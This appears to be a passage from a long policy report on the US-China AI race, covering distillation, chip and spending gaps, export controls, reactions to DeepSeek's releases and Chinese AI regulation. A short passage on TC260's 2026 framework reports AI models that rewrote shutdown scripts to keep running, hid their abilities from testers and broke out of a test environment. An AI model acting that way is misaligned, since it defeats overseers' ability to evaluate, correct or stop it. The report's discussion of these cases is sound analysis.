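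Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs to check its numbers. If the numbers are right, and an exchange contains 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges contain 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to build a frontier model, but it could improve one, because a small number of good examples can teach a model how to use knowledge it already has. DeepSeek showed this in 2025, when it greatly improved the mathematics of small models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1. Compared with those 800,000 examples, 13 million exchanges are a lot, and the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are modest.

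A model that has learned from Claude to fix software can still fix software. Distillation makes a model's score misleading only if the model does worse on unfamiliar tasks than the score suggests. Chinese models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which is evidence that this happens. It doesn't show that distillation is the cause, because practising on public tests would produce the same pattern.

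The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. American models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their outputs might learn little about how to write them. GLM-5.2 is a counterexample. This explanation predicts that it would be further behind in cybersecurity than overall, but by CAISI's measure it was four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

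Chinese success also has less suspicious explanations. Nathan Lambert, writing about the surprisingly small GLM-5.3 in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), thinks the simplest one is that Z.ai is very good at its work. Its GLM models go back to March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some time and money, but no public evidence shows how many months longer the lag would be without it.

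### Money, chips and electricity

The gap in spending is far wider. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). These plans add up to about $740 billion. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. The two Chinese plans come to roughly $40 billion a year, about one-eighteenth of the American total.

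The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese buyers, such as Tencent and the state telephone companies, and because Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Construction is also cheaper in China. But no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. Private investment is also much larger in the United States. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment there in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though including Chinese state funds would raise the second figure. Moonshot, whose model ranked third in the world, had annual recurring revenue of around $300 million in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV.

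Most of the money buys chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Chinese factories are not close to making up the difference. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and its suppliers can make many more of them. This comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries.

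Chinese companies also use chips that such figures may miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. Renting chips abroad is easier to document. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. Computing power in Malaysia or Singapore counts towards neither the American nor the Chinese share, so Chinese developers have access to more than 10 percent.

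Electricity is the one major input in which China is ahead. Chinese power stations generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as American ones, and China adds new capacity much faster. American companies wait years to connect to the grid. Cheap power lets Chinese operators run larger numbers of Huawei's chips, which need more electricity than American chips for the same work, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. The advantage would become decisive only if American data centres ran short of power while Chinese ones had enough chips to use the power available to them.

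### Export controls and the chips China didn't buy

Washington has changed the rules on chip sales almost every year since 2022:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department bars Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips from China, along with advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast but exchange data more slowly.
- October 2023: The department rewrites its limits to cover these chips too. Nvidia designs a much weaker one, the H20.
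- December 2024: The controls grow to include high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data, and more chipmaking tools.
- April to August 2025: The Trump administration stops H20 sales, permits them again, and then negotiates a 15 percent share of the revenue.
- December 2025: Trump approves sales of the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. The Commerce Department's rule in January limits shipments to half the number of chips sold in the United States.
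- November 2026: The department tightens the controls with its rule on remote access, the route through foreign data centres.

The controls took effect slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, and Chinese companies had time to stockpile. The lags measured so far therefore reflect a mix of old, weakened, smuggled and rented chips. They don't yet show the effect of the November rule, because developers had finished the models compared here before it could have any.

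Few orders followed the approval of the H200. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that Washington had licensed small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying American chips to protect demand for domestic ones. Beijing accepted slower progress on models in the short run to gain independence later. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have taken every H200 it could get, since the chip was far better than anything Huawei could supply in quantity. Beijing's choice fits a long competition better than a sprint, although it would also make sense if Beijing expected Washington to cut off supplies again.

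### How a short lag fits with a wide compute gap

China can have a seventh of America's computing power and still be only months behind, mostly because the frontier moves so fast. Models improve each year because developers get more chips and find algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result. New computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement a year. Together, these gains make developers' effective compute grow about sevenfold a year.

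If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute and both grow by a factor of *G* a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log *k* / log *G* years. If *k* and *G* are both about 7, the lag is about one year, and it stays constant as long as the ratio does. If the follower had only Huawei's chips, at 4 percent of Nvidia's output, *k* would be 25 and the lag about 20 months. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States could secure by closing the workarounds, though the calculation is too simple to confirm the forecast.

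The measured lag is shorter than a year, and several things could account for the difference. American compute is divided among half a dozen competitors, and each uses much of its share to serve customers. A follower knows which ideas have worked and can skip the experiments that failed. Distillation and rented chips help too. Benchmarks are also a poor measure of a chip shortage, because a laboratory needs few chips to run a test and very many to serve the public. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Because Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

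The short lag supports the claim that China is close in one important sense. If American laboratories stopped for six months, Chinese developers could probably match the models that were public when the pause began, at least on ordinary tasks. Passing those models would be harder, because developers that had caught up would have no proven ideas left to borrow and would have to run their own experiments, including the failed ones, with fewer chips. In Epoch AI's record from 2023 to the end of 2025, no Chinese model ever took the lead.

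The compute gap would matter more if AI took over AI research. A laboratory with seven times the computing power could then run seven times as many automated researchers, so today's lag of a few months would be a poor guide to the later gap. The compute gap would matter less if ideas proved more important than chips, or if a Chinese laboratory stole the finished model, as Aschenbrenner feared. On current evidence, Chinese developers are close enough to make American companies hurry and to make dangerous capabilities widely available within months. Their chance of reaching a decisive strategic advantage first is much smaller than their benchmark scores suggest, unless the United States stops long enough for them to build the computing power they lack.

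## How DeepSeek's releases changed perceptions

In late January 2025, a free chatbot from DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, convinced much of Washington and Wall Street that China was catching up with the United States in AI. People drew contradictory conclusions from the facts behind the alarm, most of which had been public for weeks.

### From a technical report to a market crash

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a training cost of $5.576 million. Specialists had already seen signs of what the company could do. According to a Reuters story carried by Deutsche Welle (2025), DeepSeek offered an earlier model, V2, at about 14 US cents per million tokens in May 2024, and Alibaba responded by cutting some of its prices by up to 97 percent. Few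 people outside the industry paid attention to either release.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For a preliminary version called R1-Zero, the researchers rewarded only correct answers in the right format and supplied no worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 also showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 hid. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January.

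Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent on January 27, 2025, because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. But DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier, so the crash mostly shows how late investors noticed them.

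The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump reacted more calmly, and Steidler, in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, quotes him calling the release both a "positive" and a "wakeup call" for American industry. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, mentioned the Sputnik comparison in short remarks on 27 January, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and made it the theme of a longer speech the next day.

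In the longer speech, published in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer cited a cheap chatbot as a sign that China was catching up, then warned that China could reach "the ultimate goal of AGI" first. The chatbot was good evidence that China was catching up, but it was no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI, and Schumer offered none. He nevertheless treated China's progress and its supposed pursuit of AGI as parts of one contest that Congress had to help win.

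### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's researchers multiplied the hours that their chips spent on V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
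| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

With 2,048 chips running at once, the whole job takes about 57 days. The figure is the price of a single successful training run and leaves out a good deal:

- *Research.* The researchers say explicitly that they exclude earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data.
- *The chips.* DeepSeek had to have a cluster before it could use one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation would cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price the 2,048 chips alone would cost $41 million.
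- *People and running costs.* The sum includes no salaries, and no computing power for serving the finished model to customers.
- *The teacher model.* In post-training, V3 learned from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and the table has no entry for training that model.

Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because of such omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism applies better to how commentators used the number. They compared the cost of one training run with American companies' entire spending, even though DeepSeek had stated the main exclusion in the same paragraph as the total.

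DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 later, in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, preparing training examples took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, these come to $294,000. This is the cost of turning V3 into R1, so V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 again leaves out preparatory work, in this case experiments with a smaller model on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

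Some people doubted that DeepSeek had reported its chip-hours honestly. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an independent check using standard formulas, which predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model with V3's design and training data, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the reported chip-hours without a secret breakthrough or hidden cluster, though it doesn't confirm that DeepSeek really used 14.8 trillion tokens.

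Most of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, also about 11 times V3's total. The design already existed, but DeepSeek's engineers made it work unusually well on chips that exchange data slowly.

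### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Even if accurate, the $5.6 million figure would be surprising only if models of V3's quality should have cost much more by then. Amodei argued that they shouldn't have in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 weaker than the best American models by a factor of about two, so it should have cost half as much as they did even before accounting for that fall. Multiplying the two factors, a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as an American model developed a year earlier. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

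Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If V3 was exactly on his trend, which implies an eightfold saving, Sonnet must have cost 8 × $5.576 million, or about $45 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he says V3 came close to American models only seven to ten months older. Over that shorter time the trend implies a cost 4.5 to 6.3 times lower, so for V3 to be on trend, Sonnet must have cost only $25 million to $35 million. Depending on what "a few" means, V3 could have been somewhat ahead of or behind the trend, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. Amodei was therefore right that V3 did not overturn the economics of AI, though his figures are too vague to show that it was "at best" on trend.

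He had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but some of his claims can be checked against later evidence. His guess that R1 had been very cheap to make from V3 is consistent with the $294,000 cost reported in *Nature*. He also predicted that American companies would soon achieve similar savings; *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, took 2.1 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100. His prediction that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time was less accurate, since several Chinese laboratories were still making them almost two years later.

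Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a short commentary on Amodei's essay, pointed out that it also never mentions that DeepSeek gives its models away. This matters for chip export controls, which can make a model harder to train but can't recall one that is already public. According to Deutsche Welle, the policy analyst Dean Ball said at the time that small versions of R1 would run on people's own computers, out of reach of any central control.

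### Four opposite lessons

Some commentators concluded that US export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued two days after the crash that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. A week later, Global Times' *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025) made the same argument in the Chinese state press. This argument has some merit. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, an American research centre, thought that a shortage of computing power had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations, such as its careful use of memory. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause.

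But a shortage can still hurt a company that responds to it cleverly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. V3 was also a poor test of the controls in force when it came out, because the H800 chips it was trained on were legal under the looser rules of 2022, though it did show that those rules had a large gap.

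Amodei argued that export controls were needed more than ever because companies would spend any savings on training still better models. He thought the most powerful AI would then need millions of chips, and that smugglers might hide tens of thousands but not millions. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China went further, portraying DeepSeek as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek had copied American models, sent users' data to China and reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which it might have obtained in breach of the controls. The committee wanted the controls extended and better enforced. As CyberScoop noted, it also advised preparing for the possibility that they would fail.

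In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, added that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of the H800. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes Nvidia's records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's own V3 report. Nvidia may well have helped, and the committee has more documents than it quoted, but in these passages Nvidia staff could just have been repeating what DeepSeek had published.

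*American rules should be relaxed.* DeepSeek's success was weak support for this view. American developers had faced few binding federal rules, so regulation can hardly explain how a Chinese company came close to them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and senators of both parties talked about beating China. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Congress that his "worst fears" had come true and that China had caught up. He made a better-supported point in R Street's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, where he warned that harsh immigration policies would deprive the United States of foreign talent.

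Of the lessons drawn from DeepSeek's releases, the idea that the build-out of data centres was unnecessary has held up worst. Investors acted on it when they sold Nvidia shares, and parts of the Chinese press welcomed it. Huanqiu's *锚定AI普惠"新坐标* (2025) declared that DeepSeek had broken the industry's dependence on "piling up compute". But buyers used the savings to buy more computing power, as Amodei had expected, and in January 2026 Moolenaar described Nvidia as the world's most valuable company.

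People could usually find support in DeepSeek's releases for a policy they already favoured. Advocates of export controls could take a weak Chinese model as proof that the controls worked and a strong one as proof that they needed tightening. Opponents could say that a weak model made the controls unnecessary and a strong one made them futile. Choosing between these views would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, which the release of V3 and R1 could not show.

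### Four readings of one chip

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compared official and public discussion of DeepSeek in the United States and China in the months after R1. They used American government texts and articles from Xinhua's website for official views, and Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers, for public discussion. They followed three themes (sovereignty, scale and openness) and asked how people connected each to something physical, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights.

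They found that the same Nvidia chip meant something different in each place:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials and state media** | A chokepoint that leaks | A blockade that failed |
| **Online discussion** | Nvidia's share price | Continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

Xinhua said DeepSeek had unexpectedly put China in the lead and shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated too, but pointed out that DeepSeek still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The engineers' assessment was more accurate, since no independent measurement put DeepSeek's R1 model ahead of the best American models overall.

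Liu and Widder found that both governments still believed AI requires ever more computing power. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build power stations and data centres. Liu and Widder see such reactions as part of a cycle in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

The study is useful evidence about perceptions, especially because officials and ordinary users in the same country disagreed so much. But Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical citizens, and Zhihu's moderators remove some political opinions. Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", but a comparison of texts can't establish that, because two governments could exaggerate and contradict each other about a real race.

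Some Chinese writers didn't think DeepSeek was in the same contest. The editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with what they considered DeepSeek's "human-centered" path. They claimed that China had chosen a better path, whereas Xinhua claimed that it had gone further along the same path as America.

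### What the releases were evidence of

R1's release in January 2025 should have made a careful observer more confident in China's *capability*, by an amount that depended on the observer's prior beliefs. Some experts had expected censorship to cripple Chinese chatbots. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that the Stanford economist Xu Chenggang, for example, had predicted they were unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level. R1 refuted that expectation, as well as the idea that chip controls had put China several years behind. Somebody who had read the V3 report in December had much less to learn from R1, and nobody had good reason to think that China had taken the lead. R1 came four months after OpenAI first released o1, and its method was so new and cheap that a short lag was easier to achieve than it might be later. Alibaba and Moonshot had also announced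 models that they said could match o1, so the skill was not confined to one laboratory.

The releases revealed little about intent that people couldn't have learned earlier. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek cared about AGI and not about price wars. A good model made his ambition more credible, because he evidently had the engineers to pursue it. The model wasn't evidence of whether other Chinese companies shared that ambition, or whether the Chinese leadership did, since DeepSeek would have published much the same models if Beijing had cared only about factories.

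The best evidence in January 2025 suggested that DeepSeek was a private laboratory financed by a hedge fund. Even Moolenaar concedes in his letter that DeepSeek had then looked like "a civilian AI research lab" and was on no American blacklist. In February the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, alleged "extensive" links with the Communist Party. The links it named involved state-owned companies, suppliers with military connections and favourable coverage in state media, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* (2025). Most large Chinese technology companies have similar connections. These connections are a reason to be careful about where DeepSeek sends users' data, but they don't show that the state planned or paid for R1.

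The state became more involved after DeepSeek succeeded. Xi Jinping met Liang in February 2025, and Chinese army hospitals and mobilisation offices later began using DeepSeek's models, according to reports Moolenaar cites. Because the models are free to download, the army could have done this without the company's help. Moolenaar argues that Chinese law obliges every company to cooperate with state intelligence, so the distinction between civilian and military hardly matters. He may be right when the question is whom to sell chips to. But the race premise is about what the state was trying to achieve, so it matters whether the state directed the laboratory or adopted its product.

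### Later releases and the reaction to Kimi K3

DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but a new generation of models took much longer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The anonymous sources also blamed slow data preparation, so Chinese chips may not explain the whole delay. If the account is right, the state's encouragement delayed DeepSeek, and Beijing was already putting independence from Nvidia ahead of speed, as it later did with the H200.

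DeepSeek stayed quiet in public as well. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Liang had not appeared in public since his meeting with Xi. By the time V4 Pro came out in spring 2026, DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers, and it was Moonshot that caused the next great alarm in Washington.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model came out in July 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the US lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The best measurements put the lag at months, as they had for R1. So twice in eighteen months, a Chinese model surprised Washington, and Washington overestimated how much the model had changed things.

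The policy debate, however, had changed since 2025, when Americans mostly argued about how DeepSeek got its chips and why it needed so few. K3 was too large for anyone to credit its success to being small. According to Chow, officials and analysts were now asking how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, and how to get the rest of the world to use American AI. Two of these three questions are about who uses which models, so they fit a contest for markets and influence at least as well as a race to AGI.

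Perceptions were changing inside DeepSeek too. In September 2026, after the company released V4.1-Flash, its researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and felt he couldn't stop helping to build it because other companies would do so anyway. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's post can't establish what DeepSeek's management thinks, let alone what the Chinese government thinks. But it is direct evidence that someone building Chinese frontier models reasoned as the race premise describes, with companies as the rivals he had in mind.

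## What Chinese regulation shows about haste or restraint

Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the Chinese public until the end of August, because it needed the government's permission. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without seeking government approval. People who doubt the race premise argue from such cases that a state that makes its companies wait for approval is not putting speed above everything else.

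The strength of this argument depends on what officials check and at what stage. A laboratory racing toward AGI has to train better models and use them in its own research. If officials delay only the public launch, and only to check what a chatbot says about the Communist Party, the laboratory loses some customers but can continue its research.

### What officials check, and when

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, such as those that choose which videos people see. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies have ten working days after launch to register, so the registration requirement alone does not delay a launch.

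The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do hold products back. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must test it and send the results to the CAC's local office, which tries out the model before officials in Beijing decide whether to approve it. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, invasions of privacy and unreliable answers. None of the 31 concerns loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of those.

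Officials' first draft was stricter, requiring all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect socialist values. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set companies back by months by preventing them from training on the wider internet, and that the rule never took effect in that form. Regulators relaxed the training requirements to allow better models, but kept control over the finished product's output. Approval then became fairly routine. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year.

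Most later rules address particular harms. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file, mainly to prevent fraud and rumours. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mention AI for the first time. One article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules and risk monitoring. The amendments do not require models to be licensed. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes separate rules that require everyone who operates a network in China to report cybersecurity incidents, but these apply only after something has gone wrong.

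In 2026 the government also restricted AI companions (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies name "operational loss of control" as a risk. This probably refers more often to ordinary errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than to an AI takeover, but the same safeguards could help against both.

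| Rule | Main target | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration, 2022 | Political content, consumer harm | None, since companies register after launch |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Political content, some consumer harm | Public services wait for approval |
| Content labelling, 2025 | Consumer harm, rumours | Little, once the labels work |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, 2026 | Cybersecurity, AI risks in general | None directly |
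| AI companion rules, 2026 | Consumer harm, especially to minors | Limits on one kind of product |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Consumer harm, security, some loss of control | Extra safeguards to build |
| Safety governance frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | All three, including catastrophic risk | None, since they are guidance |

Only the generative AI measures regularly make companies wait, and the tests they require are mostly about speech. Catastrophic risk appears mainly in voluntary guidance.

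### Loss of control in official guidance

The frameworks in the last row are nevertheless the best evidence that Chinese officials worry about more than speech. They come from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. In the 2024 framework, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A year later it added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario.

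The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September 2026, ten days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. It warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. American alignment researchers study the same behaviours. Including these cases suggests that the Chinese government is interested in more than chatbots and factory robots.

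In the same document, however, the committee calls promoting innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products with room for error. On catastrophic risk, it promises research into principles that people could agree on. The countermeasures can also be weak. The 2025 version acknowledged that criminals could misuse open models, and its remedy was that assessment of the spread of security flaws "should be strengthened", which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

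According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That ranking makes sense for a government that expects AGI to take a long time, but it would also suit a government that wanted AGI quickly. It is therefore better evidence about Chinese timelines than about Chinese caution.

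Chinese regulation is also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", including the security of the Party's rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state calls AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese company that reports passing a safety assessment may mean that its model avoids the subject of Tiananmen.

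### Research that needs no approval

Speech rules seem to have little effect on what a model can do. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The model was also better at programming and hacking tasks than earlier open-weight models. Moonshot could evidently satisfy the censors in Chinese, where they cared most, without weakening the skills that matter in a race.

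The 2023 measures also do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore train a much stronger model, and use it to help design the next one, without applying for anything under these measures. An intelligence explosion would begin with this kind of internal use. The exemption is the most serious problem for the claim that Chinese approval rules slow the race.

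Officials have not used their powers to stop the publication of frontier models either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable. It notes that such releases also spread the use of Chinese technology around the world. However, RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials discussed with Chinese companies export restrictions or licences for advanced models. They also considered making theft or leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law. By late October China had new AI export controls, but a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes them as "not the end of open weight".

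Such controls would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad, which might reduce misuse. They would also keep Chinese methods from American competitors, as a country trying to win a race would want. A rule that also applied to dangerous models within China would be a better sign of restraint. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce a system that grades open models by risk, which could become such a rule.

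Enforcement has also changed with the economy and Beijing's industrial aims. Regulators cracked down hard on internet companies between late 2020 and 2022, then eased off when growth was weak. The final 2023 generative AI measures were milder than the draft, and the State Council dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative plan after listing it in earlier ones. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the CAC as cautious about new binding rules and keeping its influence through TC260's guidance. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader law. The timing fits the idea that officials relax when they want growth, though they could also have been reacting to more capable models.

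Strict enforcement doesn't always mean restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the work of the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards core technologies, including AI. On her account, the regulation was partly a way to get ahead.

The delays of 2023 are still decent evidence that Beijing wasn't racing at full speed that year. Chinese companies were far behind ChatGPT, yet their government kept a leading Baidu product off the market for months to make sure it gave acceptable answers. Leaders convinced that a few months' lead could decide the future of the world would hardly have accepted this, especially since public use brings revenue and data that help build the next model. The delays are weaker evidence about 2026, when approval is routine and Chinese laboratories publish frontier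 models within months of their American competitors.

### What the laboratories promise and publish

On paper, Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of American companies. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments, promising to test their models for dangers and to be open about the results. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries.

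The companies have published little about safety testing. Anthropic, which competes with them, says that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation, and none had published one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found safety results for 31 of them. The results were out by launch day for only nine models.

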